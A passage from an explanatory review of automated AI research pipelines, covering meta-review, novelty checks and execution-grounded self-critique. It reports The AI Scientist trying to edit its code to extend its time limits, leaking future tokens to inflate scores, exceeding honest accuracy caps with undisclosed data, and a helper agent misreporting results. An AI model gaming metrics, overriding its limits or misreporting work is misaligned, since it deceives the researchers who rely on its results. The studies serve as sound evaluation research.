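The number of comparisons also rises quickly with the number of drafts. Comparing every pair among 20 drafts takes 190 comparisons, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a sensible precaution because models often chose by position in the abstract comparisons described earlier. With 380 calls, the pipeline could instead review every draft 19 times. Tournaments can use fewer calls by comparing only some pairs, but the ranking then becomes less certain.

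### How should a panel treat a lone dissent?

Averages and votes can both override a correct objection. Suppose one reviewer notices that test data leaked into a model's training and gives the paper a 2, while four others miss the leak and give it a 7. The average is 6, which is high enough for acceptance in the earlier examples, and a vote would be four to one in favor. A meta-reviewer should do better, because it can read the objection and recognize that it would invalidate the results.

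It is unclear whether automated meta-reviewers do this. The Automated Reviewer's instructions tell the meta-reviewer to be critical but also to find a consensus. The meta-reviewer works from the five reviews and apparently doesn't receive the paper, so it can judge whether an objection sounds serious but can't check it against the paper.

Discounting an objection because only one reviewer raised it is a mistake. In the Nature-family study, the scientists judged 82% of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made to be correct, and 84% of those that a human had also made. The criticisms made only by AI were slightly less likely to be highly significant (58% against 64%). These figures compare AI reviewers with human ones, so they may not apply to disagreements between models. But they suggest that a panel that keeps only widely supported comments would lose many valid ones.

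A model can also check each criticism separately instead of counting its supporters. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' judgments of correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists matched each other (85.8%). But the scientists' agreement statistics imply that they rated nearly 90% of these criticisms as correct, so a judge that approved every criticism would do about as well. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize wrong criticisms, which a useful meta-reviewer has to do.

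Researchers could use the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted to test whether a meta-reviewer weighs arguments or counts votes. They could give it four favorable reviews and a fifth that correctly identifies a planted contradiction, then replace the fifth with one that makes an equally confident but false objection. A meta-reviewer that weighs arguments would reject the paper only in the first case. One that counts votes would accept it both times, and an overcautious one would reject it both times. Running the test with and without access to the paper would also show whether the meta-reviewer needs to read it.

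## Can a pipeline tell whether its ideas are new?

A pipeline can catch some ideas that already exist in the literature, but it misses so many that passing a novelty check is weak evidence that an idea is new. Experts looked for copying in 50 machine-written proposals and papers and traced 24% of them, including three papers by The AI Scientist, to earlier work. In a 2026 test, two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than a plain prompt to the same model. Searching the literature also improved the verdicts less than one would expect.

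### How a novelty check works

Most checks search for related papers and then have a model compare the idea with them. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe a fairly complete version called Idea Novelty Checker. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts which reviewer comments will lead authors to make real changes. The check would handle it in five steps:

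1. A language model turns the idea into search queries, using keywords and likely paper titles.
2. The system runs the queries through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. It also submits the whole idea to a second search, which looks for similar passages of about 500 words and may find papers that use different terms.
3. An embedding model converts the idea and each paper into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system keeps the 100 closest papers.
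4. A language model reranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and field of application, and keeps the top ten.
5. A final model call compares the idea with the ten titles and abstracts, guided by 15 examples that experts have labeled. The idea counts as novel if it differs from every paper in purpose, method or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new field.

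The AI Scientist uses a simpler check, in which the model writes a query, reads the results and then either decides whether the idea is new or searches again, for up to ten rounds. The pipeline discards ideas that the model finds too similar to existing work. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* that each query returns at most ten papers. The pipeline does not rerank the results, so the check depends heavily on the model's choice of search terms.

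Beel and colleagues point out that later stages of the pipeline don't use the 1-to-10 novelty score the model gives its own ideas, while the "novel" label does affect what happens next. The Automated Reviewer is unlikely to correct a wrong label because it doesn't search the literature. The pipeline runs another 20 rounds of search while writing the paper, but these are for finding citations and happen after the experiments are over.

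Some automated reviewers search the literature. Wu and colleagues describe one that retrieves related papers and compares them with each of the manuscript's contributions separately. Some pipelines, however, never judge whether an individual idea is new. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), Robin, AI-Researcher and VirSci only choose among candidate ideas, so if every candidate is old, the best one could still go ahead.

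### A known technique that passed

Beel and colleagues tested The AI Scientist on recommender systems. The novelty check labeled all ten generated ideas and both seed ideas novel, including two that were already known techniques. Those two were a seed idea, adaptive learning rates, and a generated idea, "Micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model by adjusting it after each small batch of examples, and micro-batching splits those batches into smaller pieces.

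The novelty check passed all 12 ideas, so it provided no information about which ones were new. Beel and colleagues blame keyword matching. They may be right, but a search for "micro-batching" should find earlier work on the technique. The model may have seen that work and treated the focus on energy use as a new contribution. Under Shahid and colleagues' definition, applying a known technique to a new field counts as novel.

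### What experts found when they looked for copying

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a blind study in which more than 100 researchers in language processing rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, doubted this result because nobody had told the raters to look for copying. They describe the pipeline's own novelty check, which collects up to 100 papers, compares the proposal with each of the ten most similar, and removes only about 1% of proposals.

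Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written proposals and papers were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The set included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' pipeline, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts judged 14% to be direct copies of a method in one or two earlier papers, and another 10% to be largely a mix of two or three. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The total rises from 24% to 36% when cases where the authors couldn't be reached are included.

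If the check removes one proposal in 100 and 14% of the rest are direct copies, it catches roughly one copy in 15. This estimate is crude because the sample was small and included another pipeline's papers. The experts also didn't examine any human-written proposals, some of which would probably look derivative under the same scrutiny. But the check would have to be far better than this estimate suggests to be a reliable filter.

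### Where a check can fail

A novelty check can fail because it never finds the relevant earlier paper or because the model misjudges the overlap. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) tests these separately, using model-written variants of real papers. It measures whether a system can find the source paper, then whether the system recognizes that the variant isn't new.

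The first failure seems very common with simple searches. Shahid and colleagues ran versions of their checker on 58 ideas that weren't new, 45 of which came from published papers:

| Version | Ideas recognized as not new |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52 of 58 |
| Reranking by general relevance instead of purpose, method and so on | 8 |
| Embedding filter without reranking | 6 |
| Passage search only | 5 |
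| Keyword search only | 3 |

The drop from 52 to 8 is surprising because the two versions shared about eight of their ten papers. If a larger test shows a similar drop, one or two missing papers can be enough to change the verdict.

A model can have the right papers and still misjudge whether an idea is new. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) gave models each idea along with its related work. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions, each with the titles and abstracts of an average of 25 papers that the submission cited. Reviewers' ratings determine the correct score, from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly novel). None of the seven models gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas whose correct score was 1.

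The models' written justifications covered 86–90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, but their scores were still middling. GPT-5 and o3 came closest to the correct scores, with an average error of 0.93 points, but answering 3 every time would have reduced the error to 0.86. In a retest, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found that scores clustered in the middle. The benchmark may be slightly unfair to the models, because the reviewers' ratings covered significance as well as novelty.

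A check that compares an idea with one paper at a time may also miss a proposal that takes a third of its method from each of three papers, because the proposal looks different enough from each one.

An old idea can also pass a novelty check if it is reworded. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) warns that the same idea in different words may receive contradictory ratings. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o deliberately disguise 480 published papers as new proposals by paraphrasing them, and found the automated detectors inadequate. A pipeline that revises and resubmits rejected ideas could disguise old ones unintentionally, since it keeps whichever wording passes, but how often this happens is unknown.

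### How often do experts agree?

Novelty is partly a matter of opinion, so even a good checker can't match every expert. Two of the researchers who built Idea Novelty Checker rated 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. They then dropped the middle category and judged ideas only against the papers supplied. Kappa rose to 0.68, and they disagreed on eight of 51 ideas. In four of those eight cases, one researcher had overlooked a detail in a paper.

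The checker's kappa was 0.59, close to the human figure, but its 32 test ideas were presumably easier because they included only ideas on which the two experts agreed. The same experts had also labeled the examples in the checker's prompt.

| Prompt, with the same ten papers | Correct, of 32 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker | 26 | 0.59 |
| Si and colleagues' check | 25 | 0.52 |
| The AI Scientist's check | 15 | 0.05 |

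Shahid and colleagues report 13% higher agreement than the next-best system, a difference of one idea. The AI Scientist's prompt left 18 ideas undecided, and the test counted these as "not novel". Shahid and colleagues also write that the pipeline itself treats undecided ideas as novel, so its real behavior may differ from this result.

Agreement among ordinary reviewers is probably lower. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose novelty ratings were all within one point of each other, which removed 45% of the 6,410 submissions. Some may have been removed because their technical and empirical novelty scores differed, not because the reviewers disagreed.

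### Does searching beat memory?

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, compared judges that search the literature with judges that rely on what they learned in training. They avoided most of the disagreement among experts by using extreme cases:

- 154 highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that most reviewers praised as original and none called unoriginal
- 145 rejected papers with low ratings that most reviewers called unoriginal and none praised as original
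- 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced from a simple prompt, which the team assumed were less novel than the first group

The assumption about the machine-written ideas seems reasonable. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their sources and chose the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that a leading model had got wrong.

Giving the judges five related abstracts helped some models but not others. On the human-written ideas, the change in F1 score (out of 100, averaged over the two categories) ranged from −2.4 to +6.0 points across five models. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches, scored 78 on the set with machine-written ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

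Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 gave a correct verdict without the abstracts and a wrong one with them. Some of these cases involved original combinations of known parts. The model identified the parts from memory and still judged the combination original, but when it was given abstracts from separate papers on each part, it rejected theِ whole as a direct combination.

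The opposite also happened with a machine-written idea to learn representations of taste and smell from images, text, audio and molecular structure. Working from memory, GPT-5.4 classed it as a broad composition of known components. It changed its verdict to novel after being given five retrieved papers, none of which covered the whole idea. The prompt defined novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably led the model to disregard what it had learned in training.

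These results don't justify dropping the search, because the test used only papers from before March 2025, many of which were probably in the models' training data. A working pipeline must also check its ideas against papers as recent as last month's, and the main advantage of searching is that it can find papers published after a model's training data ends.

### Purpose-built checkers against a plain prompt

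The same study ran Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's check with two current models. The F1 scores it reports for each category imply the following pass rates:

| Check | Model | Original papers | Unoriginal papers | Machine-written ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's check | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 57% | 35% |
| The AI Scientist's check | GPT-5.4 | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 72% | 58% |
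| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 78% | 76% |
| Plain prompt, no search | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 24% | 3% |
| Plain prompt, no search | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 8% | 1% |

The AI Scientist's novelty check passes more than half of the unoriginal papers when it uses Claude Opus 4.6, but rejects more than four-fifths of the original ones when it uses GPT-5.4. Changing the model can make a lenient check very strict, as it can with the Automated Reviewer's acceptance threshold.

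The comparison is biased toward the plain prompt, which instructed the model to apply the standards of a leading conference and not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. Idea Novelty Checker accepts an idea even if it differs from earlier papers in only one respect, so some of its apparent mistakes are correct by its own definition. But most developers want to filter out trivial combinations, and the plain prompt did that better at a fraction of the cost.

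Small changes in the wording of a plain prompt can also reverse the verdict. In one test, the prompt included two ideas and a statement that conference reviewers had found only one of them novel, and GPT-5.4 had to pick which one. Removing the statement changed its answer on 55.8% of pairs of human- and machine-written ideas.

This instability also affects claims that one system has more original ideas than another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, it preferred the stronger model's ideas 38% of the time with one prompt and 67% with another. Model judges may also overrate the novelty of machine-written ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts.

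### What a verdict is worth

Failing to find a match is weak evidence that an idea is new. Suppose 25 of a pipeline's 100 ideas already exist, and a check never rejects a new idea. If the check catches half of the existing ideas, 14% of the remaining ideas are still not new. If it catches only one in 15, the share is 24%, close to the 25% with no check.

An idea can also pass as new because it is too vague to match any earlier paper. One pipeline's scoring instructions, printed in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), include a warning that low similarity doesn't imply novelty in such cases. A list of the closest papers, with the claimed difference from each, would be more useful than a yes or no, because a person could check it quickly.

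A very strict check can reject useful research, since a lot of it extends earlier work. Jr. AI Scientist is designed to improve on published methods, so a filter that rejected everything close to an existing paper would rule out its work. It seems better to discard only near-duplicates and let extensions through with the earlier paper cited. That would also address Gupta and Pruthi's complaint that the copied proposals didn't acknowledge their sources.

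Even a perfect novelty check wouldn't show that an idea is worth pursuing. It is easy to propose a new combination of two methods, but there is often a good reason nobody has tried it. In Si and colleagues' study, researchers rated the machine-written ideas as more novel but less feasible than the human ones. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which the ideas were carried out, and the machine-written ones scored significantly lower than the human ones.

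## Does self-critique work better when it checks code and results?

Self-critique catches more errors when the model can check code and results than when it only rereads its own text. In one test, a model auditing machine-written papers was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. But running the code can't establish that an experiment tests the paper's claim, and pipelines can also game measured results.

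### Rereading without new information

Yamada and colleagues tested unaided reflection in the Automated Reviewer by having the model reconsider each review once or twice after writing it.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | 0.72 | 45% | 15% |
| One round of reflection | 0.72 | 47% | 16% |
| Two rounds of reflection | 0.70 | 39% | 18% |

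The changes in balanced accuracy are well within the margins of error, so reflection may have helped or harmed a little. There is no sign of a large benefit.

A little arithmetic shows why reflection can easily fail. Suppose a reviewer judges a share *p* of papers correctly. On rereading, it reverses a share *a* of its wrong verdicts and a share *b* of its right ones:

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

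Self-critique raises a reviewer's accuracy only if *a* / *b* is greater than *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is its initial accuracy, *a* is the share of its wrong verdicts that it reverses, and *b* is the share of its right verdicts that it reverses. A reviewer that is right 72% of the time needs *a* / *b* to be above about 2.6. If it reverses 20% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones, *a* / *b* is only 2, and its accuracy falls to about 70%. A reviewer that starts at 90% needs *a* / *b* to be above 9.

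A model gets no new information from rereading its own verdict, so whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention that in their own tests on standard benchmarks, current leading models succeeded more often than earlier ones but were still poor at telling whether they had succeeded.

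An error message from a crashed program is much more reliable. Code that crashes nearly always has something wrong with it, so a model that revises only crashed code rarely breaks working code. In the formula, *b* is close to zero and almost any successful repair is a gain.

### How execution enters the loop

The AI Scientist gets this kind of feedback by running its code. In the mode with starting code, the coding assistant can retry a crashed experiment up to four times, and each run can last up to two hours.

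The template-free mode stores each "buggy" script with its error message and, with a preset probability, picks one of these scripts to repair instead of developing a working one. OpenAI's o3 also critiques the code after each run. To see how much a result depends on luck, the system repeats the experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. A separate script calculates means and standard deviations across the repeats.

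The coding agent in Jr. AI Scientist can read and edit files but can't run Python. The surrounding program runs the finished script and counts it as working only if a results file appears. The pipeline also converts the ablation results into tables automatically, which Miyai and colleagues say greatly reduced copying errors in the papers.

Some of The AI Scientist's checks still depend on a model's reading of the results, which can be wrong. Yamada and colleagues print the log of one project, about a method meant to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues such as color. On one dataset, accuracy for the worst-performing group of images was 81% with ordinary training and 71% with a "multi-scale" variant of the method. The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy also grew, from 10 to 16 percentage points. But the vision model wrote in its summary of the plots that the multi-scale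 variant improved robustness. The correct numbers were in the same log, so a simple program could have caught the mistake.

### What running the code can establish

Each kind of check rules out some errors and leaves others:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The program doesn't crash | Whether it implements the method in the paper |
| A rerun gives the same number | The number is reproducible | Whether the number measures the right thing |
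| New seeds give similar results | The result wasn't one lucky run | Whether every run contains the same mistake |
| The paper's numbers match the log | The paper copied the results correctly | Whether it interprets them correctly |

The denoising paper from the first section would pass the last check. Yamada and colleagues found that its main results matched the logs exactly. But the paper described an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

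A more serious problem with the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper is that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The code drew both sets at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates. The code ran, and rerunning it with new seeds would probably have produced a similar overlap. The developers found the problem by examining the code. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for better justification of the method and more varied experiments.

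An experiment can also be correct but uninformative. In the image-classifier project, ordinary training and every variant of the new method scored 100% on two of the three image collections, so those runs couldn't show whether the method helped.

### Four pitfalls in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist's template-free version, for four methodological mistakes. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In this task, a program has to accept or reject sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

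- **Inappropriate benchmark selection.** Each system chose four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard they were. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.
- **Data leakage.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest system could score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test labels. But The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, because it had used only part of the data or made up its own. The papers sometimes didn't disclose this.
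- **Metric misuse.** The systems had two equally valid accuracy measures, and the researchers added errors to the test labels that lowered one more than the other. Neither system deliberately picked the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist used neither measure in about 40% of runs.
- **Post-hoc selection bias.** The researchers took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores alone. They then had each system choose the best experiment. The AI Scientist had never picked the one with the worst training and validation scores, but after the reversal it picked that one 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

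The last result shows a problem with execution grounding itself. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods on validation data and use the test set once, at the end. Both pipelines used test scores to help choose, so the chosen method's score will tend to be too high even if every number is real.

### Detection with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these mistakes. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Data leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to include the test set in the training data and edited the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the projects from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

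| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Share found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The improvement is statistically significant for all four pitfalls. Luo and colleagues report a *p*-value of less than 10⁻⁷ for each, but this is too small for benchmark selection, where these counts give about 0.002.

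The gain makes sense because a paper that reports only the best of ten runs looks the same as one that reports the only run, but the log contains all ten. Leakage is often visible in the code that splits the data, which may be why detection improved most for leakage. The inserted leaks may also have been easier to spot than those a pipeline produces by accident.

The false alarms are a problem for automatic use, because a sound project that went through all four checks would have a 77% chance of at least one, assuming the errors were independent. The auditor was also given a description of the specific mistake to look for, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have. A newer model might raise fewer false alarms and work better without that description. Even so, a flag from this kind of audit seems most useful as a reason to run a specific test, such as counting the examples that appear in both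 the training and test sets.

Some automated reviewers already check code and results. In the Nature-family study, 74% of the papers came with source code. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the reviewer of a molecular simulation paper quoted the line of code that solves the central equation and pointed out that it had no safeguard for nearly redundant inputs. The reviewer then ran a small version of the code on such an input and got an error.

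This shows that the code can fail, but not that it failed in the simulations the paper reports. It is still a much stronger criticism than a general request for more detail, because the authors can reproduce the failure. Large repositories are harder to review this way. The median paper had 18 code files, but one had 8,285, and the AI reviewers often lost track of content spread over many files.

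### Gaming a measured result

The AI Scientist's language-modeling papers show how a real measurement can mislead. The task is to train a small model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Yamada and colleagues say a common failure was code that subtly leaked information from future tokens, which gave the model part of the answer in advance and made its score deceptively good.

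Rerunning the code would reproduce the score because the leak would still be there. A more specific test would probably catch the leak, such as changing the end of a text and checking whether the predictions for the beginning change. They shouldn't, because the model is supposed to see only what came before. But the developers have to think of that test in advance, and a pipeline that searches for high scores may find a leak they didn't expect.

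The AI Scientist also tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when some of its experiments ran over, instead of making the experiments faster.

Repeated attempts can produce a false success even without a leak. Jr. AI Scientist makes up to 50 attempts to improve a method and stops as soon as one beats the original. If every change were useless but had a 5% chance of beating the original by luck, the chance of at least one false success in 50 independent attempts would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Miyai and colleagues concede that the pipeline may have found some of its solutions by chance and that these might not work on other datasets. Testing the winning version once on data not used in the search would show whether the improvement is real.

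### Good engineering, rejected papers

Some newer systems decide which changes to keep based entirely on the results of running code. Kirgis and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lets coding agents modify their own code and keeps versions according to their scores on programming benchmarks. Another system, AIDE2, changes the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments, and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. These systems don't need a reviewer's opinion, but they only work on tasks where a program can measure success.

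Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions without such a measure, using the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One submission was about personas in language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's paper.

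The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Checking results did keep false claims out of the papers. In the personas project, a comparison with a rival method overturned the main claim. In the other project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers also found five cases in which a helper agent had misreported results, and the main agent had caught all of them.

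The main problem was the choice of experiments, which more careful execution wouldn't have fixed. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, gave up on them within hours and wrote papers about negative findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal exists.

The agents had plenty of warning. A separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in at least fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents spent less than half of their model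 budget, so lack of money doesn't explain why they didn't start again.

This suggests that better reviewing is only part of the solution, at least for open-ended research. It is also unclear how good the reviewing agent was. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so an agent that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The study is small. The graders were co-authors who knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. But the reviewing agent also rejected papers, so bias is unlikely to explain the low grades. When the researchers repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used more realistic data but again failed to make a new contribution. It used up its whole model budget in just over two days.

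### Costs, and fields without a cheap check

Checking results takes more computing than rereading text, but it is still practical for small experiments. The AI Scientist run that produced 37 papers used eight H100 processors for about 12 hours, or about 2.6 processor-hours per paper. Repeating everything three times with new seeds would add about eight processor-hours per paper. Comparing a paper's numbers with its log, or counting duplicated test examples, takes almost no computing.

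Larger projects need more money and computing time. Model calls in the two case studies cost roughly $1,000 and $1,200, nearly 100 times the cost of one of The AI Scientist's template-based papers. One late experiment in the personas project took nine hours on three processors. Few groups could afford to retrain a large language model just to check a paper.

Many fields have no quick check that a program can run. In biology or medicine, a program can rerun the analysis but can't detect a contaminated sample or a wrongly recorded dose. Luo and colleagues describe Robin, a system that proposes drug candidates for human researchers to test in the laboratory, so each round of feedback takes laboratory time. Automated laboratories may eventually make some chemistry experiments quick to repeat, but a clinical trial or a long-term field study will still take months or years.
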